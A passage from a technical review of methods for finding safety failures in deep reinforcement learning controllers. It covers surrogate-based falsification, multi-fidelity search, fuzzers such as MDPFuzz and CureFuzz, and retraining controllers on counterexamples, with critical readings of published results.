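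Shi and colleagues also tested larger networks, with three layers of 1,200, 900 and 800 neurons, on three of the tasks. Synthify again succeeded in every search. PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in every search on the self-driving task and in none on the pendulum, in line with the main results. However, its success rate on the cart-pole dropped from 99.8% to 17.6%. The plant and the requirement had not changed, so a standard search can succeed almost every time on one DRL controller and usually fail on another trained for the same task.

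### Why did more searches succeed?

A faster controller allows more searches in ten minutes, but speed cannot explain the higher falsification rate in the experiment with a fixed number of searches. Shi and colleagues removed parts of Synthify to see which ones mattered. Because they built Synthify on PSY-TaLiRo's simulated annealing, their results can be shown in one comparison. Each entry gives the falsification rate, then the coverage.

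| | Search on the whole specification | Search on one sub-specification at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 54.5%; 35.3% | 51.7%; 53.1% |
| Linear program | 100%; 46.0% | 100%; 83.9% |

The linear program raised the falsification rate from about 50% to 100%, whether or not Synthify split the specification. Masking therefore cannot explain why PSY-TaLiRo failed on the pendulum, lane keeping and the eight-car platoon. Splitting the specification mainly improved coverage, with both the real network and the linear program.

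In a further test, Shi and colleagues kept the linear program but never adjusted it after a false hit. The falsification rate dropped to 87.5% and the coverage to 71.4%. Since 87.5% is exactly seven eighths, Synthify may have failed completely on one task and succeeded every time on the others.

Some of the speed gain comes from the higher success rate, because only a failed search uses all of its steps. On the four-car platoon, 58% of PSY-TaLiRo's searches failed, which helps explain why its 50 searches took 1,463 seconds and Synthify's took 81. Without the linear program, Synthify's searches averaged 781.3 seconds instead of 97.0, but these averages may cover different tasks, because 97.0 is the average for the five tasks that PSY-TaLiRo could falsify.

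The success rate is probably higher because the linear program gives the search an easier landscape. Suppose the starting position x lies between 0 and 10 and the real controller fails only above 9.98. Its robustness is +1 below that point and −1 above it, so the search has no slope to follow. Running 100 random simulations would find the failure only 18% of the time.

Now suppose the surrogate's robustness is 9.975 − x. It falls steadily as x rises, so even a simple search soon finds values of x above 9.975, where the surrogate fails. The real controller also fails in four fifths of that range.

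A real network could produce this flat landscape if it corrects most disturbances equally well. A linear program that corrects them less well would reveal which disturbances are hardest to handle. The self-driving program also has a bias. With the car pointing along the road, it steers straight ahead only when d is about −0.87 metres. If the network steers towards the middle of the road, the surrogate car has less room on one side and may leave the road more easily.

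A worse controller alone would not be enough, because its failures also have to occur with the real network. Shi and colleagues counted an average of 2.1 false hits per 50 searches, so about 96% of the surrogate's hits were real. The search makes extra attempts after a false hit, but false hits were too rare for those attempts to explain the higher success rate.

However, Shi and colleagues did not measure the landscape, and some of the baseline results are surprising. On the pendulum, PSY-TaLiRo found no failures in 500 searches (up to 50,000 simulations), while Synthify found one in every search. All eight controllers were already known to fail in ordinary simulation, although some of the limits were different. A difference in the set-up, such as the range of starting states, could also produce this gap and should be ruled out.

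A researcher could test the explanation directly by starting both searches from the same inputs and recording the robustness under both controllers at every step. If the explanation is right, the surrogate's robustness should fall steadily on paths where the network's stays flat. The researcher could also try other optimisers on the real network, since PSY-TaLiRo with simulated annealing was the only baseline.

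### How closely does the program copy the network?

Shi and colleagues scaled all outputs to between 0 and 1 and measured an average difference of 0.19 between the program and the network. They consider this small, but two numbers drawn at random from that range differ by only 0.33 on average. The difference was 0.31 for the cart-pole and 0.40 for the oscillator, so those programs are hardly close copies of their networks.

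A closer match did not mean fewer false hits either. The self-driving and quadcopter programs were the closest to their networks, with average output differences of 0.07 and 0.10, but they had 3.5 and 6.3 false hits per 50 searches. The oscillator program was a looser match and had none. For falsification, the program needs to fail on the same inputs as the network, and the average output difference does not measure that.

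This kind of program also suits only controllers with a few numerical inputs. For a controller that reads a 100-by-100-pixel camera image, the program would need 10,001 coefficients for each output. Shi and colleagues name handling images and video as the method's main limitation. They suggest compressing the input first or using a small neural network as the surrogate.

### How much does the choice of requirement matter?

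At ε = 0.9, Synthify's choice of sub-specification is mostly random. In the self-driving task, it picks the one with the lowest robustness so far 32.5% of the time and each of the other three 22.5% of the time. With 30 sub-specifications, it picks the lowest-robustness one 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time.

Shi and colleagues chose this setting by trying eleven values of ε on the same eight tasks. Averaging their results gives coverage of 58.7% with no random choice, 89.4% at ε = 0.9 and 80.6% with a fully random choice. (Their printed averages are slightly higher.) Most of the advantage of 0.9 over a fully random choice comes from a single lane-keeping limit. In the main experiment, 0.9 gave only 83.9%, so a fully random choice might do almost as well.

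Always picking the limit with the lowest robustness works poorly because a limit the search has already broken has negative robustness, so the search returns to it. The rule also compares margins in different units. Random picks avoid both problems, but they waste effort on limits that cannot be broken. On the pendulum, Synthify broke only one of the four limits, so about two thirds of its picks went to the other three. This may be why it took about 25 seconds per counterexample there, compared with about one second on the cart-pole.

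### Choosing between a cheap and an accurate simulator

After Synthify replaced the network with a linear program, simulating the plant took 66.3% of its run time. A simpler simulator can reduce that time, but some of the failures found with it may not occur in the accurate one. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) proposed a search that chooses between the two simulators before each run.

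The method extends Bayesian optimisation with a model of how the two simulators' robustness values are related:

$$\rho_{\text{accurate}}(e) = \eta\,\rho_{\text{cheap}}(e) + \rho_{\text{gap}}(e)$$

Here e is the input, η is a constant that the method estimates, and the gap is a Gaussian process that models the remaining difference. If the fast simulator gives a robustness of 2, η is 0.9 and the estimated gap is −0.5, the model predicts 1.3 on the accurate simulator. Each run on the fast simulator therefore improves the prediction for the accurate one.

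For each combination of input and simulator, the method estimates how much a run would reduce uncertainty about which input gives the lowest robustness. It divides this information gain by the computation the run requires and chooses the combination with the highest score. Suppose an accurate run requires 5 units of computation and would gain 0.6 units of information, while a less accurate run requires 1 and would gain 0.2. The scores are 0.12 and 0.2, so the method chooses the less accurate run. As the less accurate simulator provides less new information, its gain may drop to 0.1, and the accurate run then has the higher score.

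In the 2022 experiments, Shahrooei and colleagues assumed that a run on the accurate simulator took five times as much computation as a run on a less accurate one. The less accurate simulators were copies of the accurate one with added sensor noise or rounded values, which need not run faster. On three tasks from Gym, the method made about 10% to 24% fewer runs on the accurate simulator. Even if each avoided run was replaced by only one on a less accurate simulator, total computation would fall by at most 19% at the assumed ratio.

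In *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) measured the computation needed on five tasks built on Gym with DRL controllers. They ran one version of the method with two simulators and another that added a third, intermediate one. The savings below are reductions in computation per real counterexample, relative to ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the accurate simulator.

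| Task | DRL algorithm | Cost of an accurate run, if the cheapest costs 1 | Share of accurate runs, two simulators | Saving, across both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | PPO | 20.8 | 23% | 32–50% |
| Lunar lander | DDPG | 4.5 | 27% | 65–69% |
| Highway driving | DQN | 14.5 | 11% | 18–26% |
| Motorway merging | DQN | 2.6 | 8% | 3–58% |
| Roundabout | DQN | 27.2 | 13% | 61–70% |

For merging, the paper attributes the 58% saving to the version with three simulators. That version made half of its runs on the accurate simulator, so the paper has probably swapped the figures for the two versions.

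With the same number of runs, ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the accurate simulator found more real counterexamples than the two-simulator version on every task except the lunar lander. On the cart-pole, a run of the two-simulator version used on average about 27% as much computation as a run on the accurate simulator, but the computation per real counterexample fell by only 32–50%, so the method must have found only about half as many real counterexamples per run. It therefore helps when computation is the limit, but not when the number of runs is fixed.

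The choice of baseline also matters. TuRBO-1, a version of Bayesian optimisation that searches a small region around the best input so far, found the most counterexamples on the cart-pole, highway and merging tasks. On the highway task, it also used less computation per counterexample than the three-simulator method.

The savings are not measured in computing time alone. Shahrooei and colleagues multiply the ratio of running times by a factor that increases as the simulators' runs become less similar. This may be a sensible way to steer the search, but a 50% saving on this measure doesn't mean half the computing time.

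The second problem is that some of the failures are trivial, because they would happen with any network. The cart-pole search can shift the starting position by up to 2 units and the pole's angle by up to 0.2 radians, but the limits are 1 unit and 9 degrees (0.157 radians). If the cart normally starts near the centre with the pole upright, about 60% of the allowed starting states break a limit before the controller acts.

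The labels "cheap" and "accurate" can also be misleading. Shahrooei and colleagues used Gym's ordinary cart-pole settings for the low-fidelity version and doubled the force on the cart for the accurate one, partly to make the task harder. The low-fidelity version also stops after 150 steps instead of 450, so it cannot show later failures.

### Learning the whole system from data

Kundu and colleagues' tool, FlexiFal, replaces the plant and controller together. Its two variants learn different things from randomly simulated runs.

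The first, NNFal, trains a neural network to predict the system's state from the starting state, the input signal and the time. It then uses existing tools for attacking or verifying neural networks to find an input for which the predicted state is unsafe. If the real system is safe on that input, NNFal excludes the input and repeats the search. It does not retrain the network, so the prediction error that caused the false hit remains.

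The second variant, DTFal, trains a decision tree to predict the robustness directly. The tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether a value is at most 4.18, and each path through it ends in a predicted robustness. DTFal finds a path that ends in a negative prediction. The conditions along that path define a region of inputs, and DTFal samples inputs at random from this region and runs them on the real system. If it finds too few counterexamples, it adds the new runs to its data and retrains the tree.

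Kundu and colleagues tested both variants on 37 problems, with ten attempts at each. DTFal found at least one counterexample on 33 problems and NNFal on 14. NNFal could not attempt 13 of the problems because it handles only requirements to avoid a set of unsafe states. Training each of its networks also took between 0.1 and 4.3 hours. On one two-tank problem, DTFal found a counterexample in about two seconds, including the time to collect data and train the tree.

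The tree is especially useful when a tester wants many counterexamples, because a region that contains one failure often contains more. On a problem where a simulated F-16 must not hit the ground, DTFal found its first counterexample after 400 simulations and 49 more in the next 100.

DTFal usually needed more simulations than other tools to find a single failure. Kundu and colleagues used trial and error to find the smallest amount of training data that still led to failures. The reported counts presumably leave out those earlier attempts, so a tester with a new system would need more simulations than reported.

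One of DTFal's best results also needs checking. It falsified a fuel-control problem after an average of 21 simulations, but none of the other tools in the comparison falsified it. Failures must have been common in the inputs that DTFal searched, so the other tools may have used a different input range or model.

FReaK, another surrogate-based falsifier, needs very few simulations. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, it learns a linear model of the whole system, computes the states that the model can reach, and uses an exact optimisation method to find the run with the lowest robustness. In results compiled by Kundu and colleagues, it found violations of the automatic transmission's speed limit of 120 in all ten attempts, after an average of 4.5 simulations. This supports the idea that a linear surrogate can make the search itself much easier, though FReaK's surrogate replaces the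 whole system, not just the controller.

None of the nine physical systems in the FlexiFal tests is described as having a DRL controller. A surrogate for the whole closed loop could in principle model such a controller, but it would have to learn the behaviour of both the network and the plant.

### Failures that the surrogate does not have

All of these methods can miss a failure that the surrogate does not reproduce. In the earlier example, the real controller failed when x was above 9.98. If the surrogate's robustness were x + 1 instead of 9.975 − x, the search would move towards x = 0, find no violation and never test the real controller above 9.98.

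A false hit takes one extra simulation to check and shows where the surrogate is wrong, but a failure that the surrogate misses can go unnoticed. Synthify adjusts its surrogate program only after a false hit, so it corrects places where the program is less safe than the real controller but doesn't search for places where the program is safer. NNFal has the same weakness. The method of Shahrooei and colleagues is better protected because it doesn't use the accurate simulator only to check earlier hits, and the additional runs can reveal failures that the less accurate simulator misses.

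Rare failures are especially hard for surrogates trained on random runs. DTFal's tree predicts the average robustness of the training runs that reach the same leaf, so it cannot predict a value below the lowest in its data. If every training run is safe, the tree predicts no failures, and DTFal samples the region whose predicted robustness is closest to zero.

A cheaper substitute sometimes finds more failures. On two problems, none of 2,000 random runs failed, but DTFal found a counterexample in all ten attempts. The approach did poorly on the transmission's speed limit, which very few inputs break. In the main comparison of the two variants, DTFal found no counterexample to that limit within an hour in any attempt, and NNFal succeeded in one of ten.

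Another approach is to simplify the system without losing the behaviour that matters for the requirement. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) derives a simpler system that is meant to be equivalent to the full one for the property under test, and reports complete accuracy in detecting bugs in its case study. Deciding what can safely be left out requires enough knowledge of the software and the physics. This decision is hard for a DRL controller because any of the network's weights may affect the command.

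A tester can measure how many failures a fitted surrogate misses by finding counterexamples directly on the real system and running them on the surrogate. If only 60 of 100 also fail on the surrogate, it misses at least some of the other 40, and the tester should keep part of the budget for searching the real system.

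## How do fuzz testing and other failure searches differ from falsification?

Fuzzing is a standard way to test software. A program makes many small changes to known inputs and runs each one to see whether it causes a crash. Researchers have adapted the method to DRL controllers, and others have built searches that look for failures in whole episodes, near dangerous states or in altered plants. They compare with falsification as follows:

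| Method | What the search varies | What counts as failure | What guides the search | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Input signal or initial state | STL violation | Robustness | Usually the first counterexample |
| Fuzzing | Initial state or surroundings | Crash or failed task | Reward, sensitivity, novelty | Every failure found in the time allowed |
| Genetic search over episodes | Sequences of states and actions | Unsafe state | Reward, predicted failure, uncertainty | An archive of failures |
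| Boundary-state testing | The moment the controller takes over | Unsafe state soon afterwards | Systematic exploration of the environment | Share of tests failed |
| Tolerance falsification | Plant parameters | STL violation | Robustness and size of the change | Smallest harmful change found |
| Differential testing | Initial state | Lower reward than a rival controller | Reward gap, novelty, different behaviour | Every case found |

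A falsifier can stop at its first counterexample, but fuzzers keep searching until time runs out because developers want to see the range of a controller's faults. Fuzzing studies therefore count failures, whereas falsification studies count successful searches. A high failure count does not show that a method can find rare failures, because one common weakness can cause thousands of crashes.

Fuzz testing and falsification use similar failure criteria but describe them in different terms. In Gym's mountain-car task, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A typical fuzzing study records a "crash" if the car has not passed position 0.5 within 200 steps. The STL formula F[0,200] (position ≥ 0.5) expresses nearly the same requirement, and its robustness is the car's maximum position minus 0.5. A falsifier would minimise this robustness, but the fuzzers described here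 use the controller's total reward instead.

### MDPFuzz and CureFuzz

Pang and colleagues introduced MDPFuzz in 2022. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, set out its steps:

1. Draw random starting states, run the controller from each one and store them in a pool. The stored states are the "seeds".
2. Shift each seed slightly, run the controller again and record how much the total reward changes. This is the seed's sensitivity.
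3. Pick a seed with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, change it slightly and run the controller from the new state.
4. If the run ends in a crash, record it. Otherwise, add the new state to the pool if it earned less reward than the original seed or if the run was novel.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

With three seeds of sensitivity 1, 3 and 6, the fuzzer picks them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time.

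To judge novelty, MDPFuzz estimates how likely a run's states s₀, s₁, … are, given the earlier runs:

$$d = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \frac{p(s_t,\, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

A low value means the run is unlike earlier ones. Two statistical models, each a weighted sum of bell curves, give the probabilities of single states and of pairs of consecutive states.

Reward is a weaker guide than robustness if the reward function leaves out the safety requirement. In the MathWorks cruise-control tutorial, a car that follows a steady lead car too closely can still earn full reward. Reward alone would not lead MDPFuzz to keep such a run and search near it.

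CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, describe, measures novelty with two small neural networks. One has random weights that never change. The other learns to reproduce its outputs on the states that the fuzzer has seen. The second network predicts well on familiar kinds of state and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its average error over a run measures how new the run is. A seed's chance of selection is proportional to its "energy":

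$$E = e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta n} + \gamma q$$

Here r is the total reward, n is the novelty, and q is the distance between the final states of two runs that start almost identically. The constants α, β and γ balance the three terms. He et al. call q "robustness", but it is unrelated to robustness in STL.

In 12-hour tests, CureFuzz found an average of 658 crashes in a controller for a two-legged walking robot, compared with 126 for MDPFuzz. On a DRL driving controller, the figures were 295 and 120. In a game where three agents must avoid each other, G-Model, which uses a generative model to propose new test scenarios, found 185 collisions to CureFuzz's 85, mostly near the edge of the arena. The comparison did not include random testing.

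### Does the guidance beat random testing?

Mazouni and colleagues found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In the three-agent game, for instance, the code stored each run's final state in the pool instead of its initial state, so new tests began where old ones had ended. They rewrote the tool and tested it on seven tasks, including cart-pole, with 5,000 tests per search. They also tested a version without the novelty model and a random baseline.

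Removing the novelty model never reduced the number of failures found, and raised it by 175% on an aircraft collision-avoidance task and by 33% on driving. On every task except driving, calculating novelty also took longer than running the tests. This is consistent with doubts about neuron coverage, another measure of novelty that adds little to the search.

Both versions of MDPFuzz beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, a lunar lander that fails from about 0.5% of starting conditions, all three methods did equally well. Mazouni and colleagues then ran four million evenly spaced tests and found that the lander's failures cluster in parts of the input space. Such clusters should help a search that makes small changes to promising inputs, but they did not help either version of MDPFuzz.

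The broadest current evidence comes from *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026), which compared random testing with five fuzzers on three DRL controllers, one each for mountain car, the two-legged robot and driving in the CARLA simulator. Each method ran for 12 hours, five times per task. The controllers failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random tests, respectively.

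Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained controller passed the same test. This rule excludes tests that no controller could pass, which are also a problem in falsification. It may also exclude real faults that the two controllers share.

Besides MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and G-Model, the study included SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it resembles earlier ones, and QDFuzz, which looks for failures across different kinds of behaviour. Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz, citing the finding that simpler guidance works better. The table gives the average number of distinct failures, followed by the share of tests that produced one.

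| Method | Mountain car | Two-legged robot | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731; 0.91% | 8,026; 1.81% | 157; 6.61% |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861; 1.31% | 11,945; 3.32% | 291; 15.19% |
| CureFuzz | 1,045; 1.21% | 1,000; 1.14% | 140; 6.33% |
| G-Model | 1,210; 0.49% | 1,050; 1.04% | 188; 7.92% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048; 1.21% | 97; 1.32% | 77; 3.81% |
| QDFuzz | 5,455; 1.20% | 7,330; 5.56% | 195; 9.02% |

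MDPFuzz was the only method to beat random testing on all three tasks. It led random testing by 2% on mountain car, 49% on the robot and 85% on driving. The driving result is uncertain, because the standard deviation across the five runs was 55% of MDPFuzz's average. Random testing came second on mountain car and the robot, well ahead of three of the purpose-built fuzzers.

Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's lead largely to its speed. That helps explain why it beat CureFuzz, which ran only about a fifth as many tests on mountain car, but not why it beat random testing, which ran 24% to 40% more tests than MDPFuzz on every task. MDPFuzz beat random testing because a larger share of its tests failed, so its guidance does seem to work. On the robot, QDFuzz had the highest share of failed tests, but it ran far fewer tests and so did not find the most failures. With a slower simulator, it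 might have.

CureFuzz's low counts may come partly from how it manages seeds. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds so aggressively that they ran out within four hours on mountain car and eight hours on the robot. On the robot, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in every run, the same as its number of starting seeds. That count seems to reflect a limit of one failure per seed more than how well curiosity guides the search.

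These results also reverse the earlier ranking of CureFuzz and MDPFuzz on the two-legged robot. In the CureFuzz paper's timing comparison, MDPFuzz took 0.97 seconds for a step that took CureFuzz 0.011 seconds. MDPFuzz's original novelty model may therefore explain much of its lower ranking in the earlier results.

On driving, MDPFuzz found the least varied failures. When Kang and colleagues grouped the failed runs by similarity, MDPFuzz's fell into only 2 groups, compared with an average of 6.2 for random testing and 10.4 for G-Model. Two is probably the minimum the grouping method can return, since it appears throughout the results with no variation. Different fuzzers also found failures from almost entirely different seeds, so running two of them should reveal more than running one for twice as long.

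### Breeding failures from recorded runs

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm to search over episodes. Each episode is a full run of the controller, stored as a sequence of states and actions.

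The search favours episodes with any of three properties:

- a low total reward
- a high probability of failure, as predicted by a machine-learning model
- a small average gap between the controller's preference for its chosen action and for the next best one, which indicates uncertainty

The prediction model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. Its input is a list of which kinds of state occur in the episode. STARLA treats two states as the same kind if the controller values every available action about equally in both:

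$$\left\lceil \frac{Q(s_1,a)}{d} \right\rceil = \left\lceil \frac{Q(s_2,a)}{d} \right\rceil \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Q(s,a) is the network's estimate of future reward after action a in state s, and d sets how coarse the grouping is. With d = 1, values of 41.2 and 41.9 count as equal, but 42.3 does not. On cart-pole, this setting reduced about 250,000 recorded states to 1,035 groups, and the model predicted failures with 97% accuracy. With d = 0.005, accuracy was 63%, because few states recurred often enough to learn from.

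STARLA combines two episodes by cutting each at a state of the same kind and swapping the tails, which takes no simulation. It alters an episode by changing one state slightly and simulating the rest. It archives every episode that meets at least one of the three goals, and runs the controller on the final candidates to check them.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on two controllers trained with deep Q-learning. A failure occurred when the cart left its track or the mountain car crossed the left edge of its valley. The table gives the average number of failures for the same number of executed episodes.

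| Task | Initial runs counted in the budget? | Episodes | Random testing | STARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | No | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 |
| Cart-pole | Yes | 6,941 | 2,291 | 2,861 |
| Mountain car | No | 2,948 | 390 | 466 |
| Mountain car | Yes | 4,448 | 591 | 657 |

STARLA found 11% to 32% more failures, but these controllers fail easily. About a third of random cart-pole runs failed, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare failures. Fewer than half of the episodes that STARLA executed on cart-pole were real failures, even though the model was accurate. The model learned from real runs, and spliced episodes may differ enough from those runs to make its predictions wrong.

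Some of STARLA's failures are also weaker evidence than a falsifier's counterexample. When the controller departs from a stored episode during the final check, STARLA replaces the observed state with the stored one and continues if the controller then picks the expected action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this by noting that in 94% of such replacements on cart-pole, the cosine distance between the two states was below 0.25. But state vectors within that distance can still be up to 41 degrees apart, and cosine distance ignores their lengths. A tester may therefore be unable to reproduce the failure from its starting state alone.

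### Handing over control near danger

Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, look for dangerous situations before involving the controller. Their program explores the environment by depth-first search, which follows one sequence of actions until it reaches an unsafe state, then backs up and tries another. It stops once it finds a sequence that completes the task.

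Boundary states are the states on this route where the search had to back up. From each of them, at least one action leads to certain failure, but another leads to safety. The tester replays the route up to a boundary state, hands control to the DRL controller and checks whether the controller reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps.

In a random environment, the search has to repeat each action to see its possible outcomes. By the same calculation as for random restarts, it needs 22 repetitions to have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time.

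Tappler and colleagues tested controllers for the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, giving each one 40 steps after the handover. A controller that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of the basic tests, while one with a larger set of actions failed about 38%. Tests that handed over slightly before or after a boundary state found more failures.

These percentages don't measure failure rates in normal play, because a controller might never reach some of the boundary states by itself. The method also tests only the dangers along one route. To apply it to a continuous plant such as a car, testers would have to group similar states and limit the choice of actions, or the search would never finish.

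### The smallest change that breaks the specification

A controller can pass every test in its training simulator and fail on a real car with slightly different steering. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, search for the smallest such difference that causes a violation. They describe the plant by parameters δ, with δ₀ for the normal values, and solve

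$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \delta - \delta_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\sigma}\; \rho(\varphi, \sigma) < 0$$

where σ ranges over the runs possible in the altered plant. In one benchmark, a car must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit, and δ holds two multipliers that scale the effect of its steering and speed commands.

An ordinary falsifier could minimise the sum of the distance and the robustness, but this can favour a larger change when the tester wants the smaller one. For example, a change of 0.1 with a robustness of −0.01 gives a sum of 0.09, while a change of 0.4 with a robustness of −0.5 gives a lower sum of −0.1.

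Zhang and colleagues therefore use two searches. The outer search tries changes to the plant, and the inner search runs ordinary falsification on each altered plant. They used CMA-ES for both, with 100 outer and 100 inner steps, and gave the single-search baseline the same 10,000 simulations. A third version also guides the outer search by how similar the worst runs are in the altered and normal plants. The table shows the smallest harmful change found in three attempts, on a normalised scale.

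| Benchmark | Single search | Two searches | Two searches plus similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circular track | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Cruise control | Not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

Separating the searches helped on every benchmark where a comparison was possible, though by only 1% on the water tank. The similarity measure helped on four of the six. A change of 2% of the scale was enough to break the lander's specification.

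### Poor decisions that are not unsafe

A cruise controller that brakes for no reason can still satisfy every safety requirement. To find poor decisions like this, a tester needs to know what a better controller would have done. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the tested controller's runs to train a second controller for comparison.

The tool Delta first runs CureFuzz for two hours and records everything the controller does. It then trains a rival controller, called the challenger, on these recordings without further simulation. Finally, a second two-hour fuzzing search runs both controllers from the same starting states and reports an "optimality bug" whenever the challenger earns more reward.

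Delta reported an average of 2,518 bugs per task across five tasks. That was 50.2% more than the best existing fuzzer on each task when all the fuzzers used the same challenger. The evaluation had no random baseline either.

The bug counts need careful reading because He and colleagues left Delta's minimum reward difference at zero, so any difference counts, however small. On mountain car, reaching the hilltop one step sooner is enough to count as a bug in the slower controller. The challenger and the tested controller averaged almost the same reward there (−128.2 and −129.8), so each would probably beat the other from many starting states. Comparing two equally good controllers could therefore yield thousands of "bugs" in each.

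On cart-pole, the bugs are also safety failures. The controller earns reward for each step until the pole falls, the cart leaves the track or 500 steps have passed, so it can earn less than the challenger only by failing early. The two are easier to tell apart in walking robots, because a robot can stay upright and still move slowly or waste effort.

### Which of these searches can stall?

Boundary-state testing does not follow a score downhill, so it cannot get stuck in a local optimum and can fail only by running out of time. STARLA's population and three separate goals give it some protection against local optima. If reward gives the search no direction, uncertainty or the predicted probability of failure may still guide it.

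Fuzzers keep many candidates too, so a single dead end does not stop them, but they can still spend most of their effort on a few seeds. If a fuzzer picks seeds in proportion to their sensitivity, and 10 seeds in a pool of 1,000 are 200 times as sensitive as the rest, those 10 receive 67% of the picks. The fuzzer also adds altered copies of them to the pool, which concentrates the search further. Kang and colleagues warn that MDPFuzz's sensitivity guidance may lead to local optima, and the repetitive driving failures it finds are consistent with this.

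Delta's formula has a similar risk. It scores a seed partly by the exponential of the reward gap, so a gap of 10 adds about 22,000 to the score and a gap of 50 adds about 5 × 10²¹. Total rewards on the walking tasks run into the thousands, so unless the tool rescales them, it could pick the same seed nearly every time, even from a large pool.

Tolerance falsification has the same problem because its inner search is an ordinary falsifier. If that search gets stuck and misses a failure on a slightly altered plant, the outer search counts the change as harmless and moves on to larger ones. The controller then appears to tolerate more change than it does.

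## Does training on the failures make controllers safer?

Developers can use counterexamples as training scenarios. If a falsifier finds a braking pattern that makes a cruise controller follow too closely, the developer can add that pattern to the simulator and train the network on it. In the few published experiments, this usually made violations rarer, in one case by a factor of about 300. In another experiment, ships obeyed the traffic rules more often but reached their destinations much less often. None of these tests rules out failures that the falsifier cannot find.

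### The training loop

1. Train the controller in ordinary scenarios.
2. Run a falsifier on it and collect the counterexamples.
3. Add them to the training scenarios and train further.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the falsifier finds nothing.

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, write the third step as a constrained optimisation:

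$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{the run from } s \text{ is safe for every } s \in S^c$$

G is the total discounted reward, and S^c is the set of counterexamples found so far. The set has to keep earlier counterexamples because otherwise the network can start repeating an old fault while it learns to avoid a new one.

When the repair loop ends, the final controller is safe if a complete verifier searched for failures, but if a falsifier did, we know only that its last search found none. The loop may also never end, since each repair can create a new failure. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that the loop can run forever when the inputs are unbounded, but leaves the question open for neural networks with bounded inputs.

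### A falsifier instead of a learned adversary

An older method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, trains a second network to obstruct the controller. This adversary needs its own reward, usually the negative of the controller's. If a driving controller is rewarded for speed as well as safety, the adversary can earn reward by slowing the car down without endangering it. A developer could design a special reward for the adversary, but that is hard for rules about sequences of events, such as a ban on overtaking on the right except in congested traffic. A falsifier can work directly from the formula that expresses the rule.

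*Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and Althoff, 2020) compared the two approaches on a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise controller, both trained with PPO. The controlled car must never hit the car ahead or drive backwards. Each network first trained for 200,000 steps without an adversary, because early interference slowed its learning. After that, S-TaLiRo ran every ten training iterations and used the cross-entropy method to produce ten scenarios, each with a starting position, speed and acceleration pattern for the lead car.

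Wang and colleagues trained ten controllers for each method and tested them in 28,037 scenarios based on recorded German motorway traffic and another 28,037 with random acceleration. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| System | Test scenarios | No adversary | Learned adversary | Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking assistant | Recorded traffic | 4.59% | 2.70% | 0.015% |
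| Braking assistant | Random | 6.05% | 3.59% | 0.025% |
| Cruise control | Recorded traffic | 0.24% | 0.17% | 0% |
| Cruise control | Random | 0.33% | 0.26% | 0% |

For the braking assistant in recorded traffic, that is a drop from about 1,290 collisions per controller to about four. These test scenarios did not come from the falsifier, so the controllers could not pass by memorising counterexamples. But the scenarios are fairly mild. Wang and colleagues left falsified scenarios out of the test because a controller is bound to score badly on them. The results show a much lower failure rate in ordinary traffic, but not whether a new search would still make the finished controllers fail.

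Wang and colleagues argue that the falsifier did better because the learned adversary sought low reward, which doesn't always mean danger. This is plausible for cruise control, where the reward also penalises slow driving. It doesn't fit the braking assistant, which loses a point only for colliding or reversing, so its adversary could earn reward only by causing a violation. A likelier reason is that near misses earned that adversary nothing, whereas the falsifier could use robustness to measure how close each run came to a violation. The learned adversary also trained for only one iteration for every ten of the controller's.

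The braking reward also does not measure whether the safer controllers drove more slowly, since a car that stopped and stayed put would earn a perfect score. In cruise control, the controllers trained with the falsifier earned slightly more reward than the others, so there is no sign that they gave up speed for safety.

### Ships that have to give way

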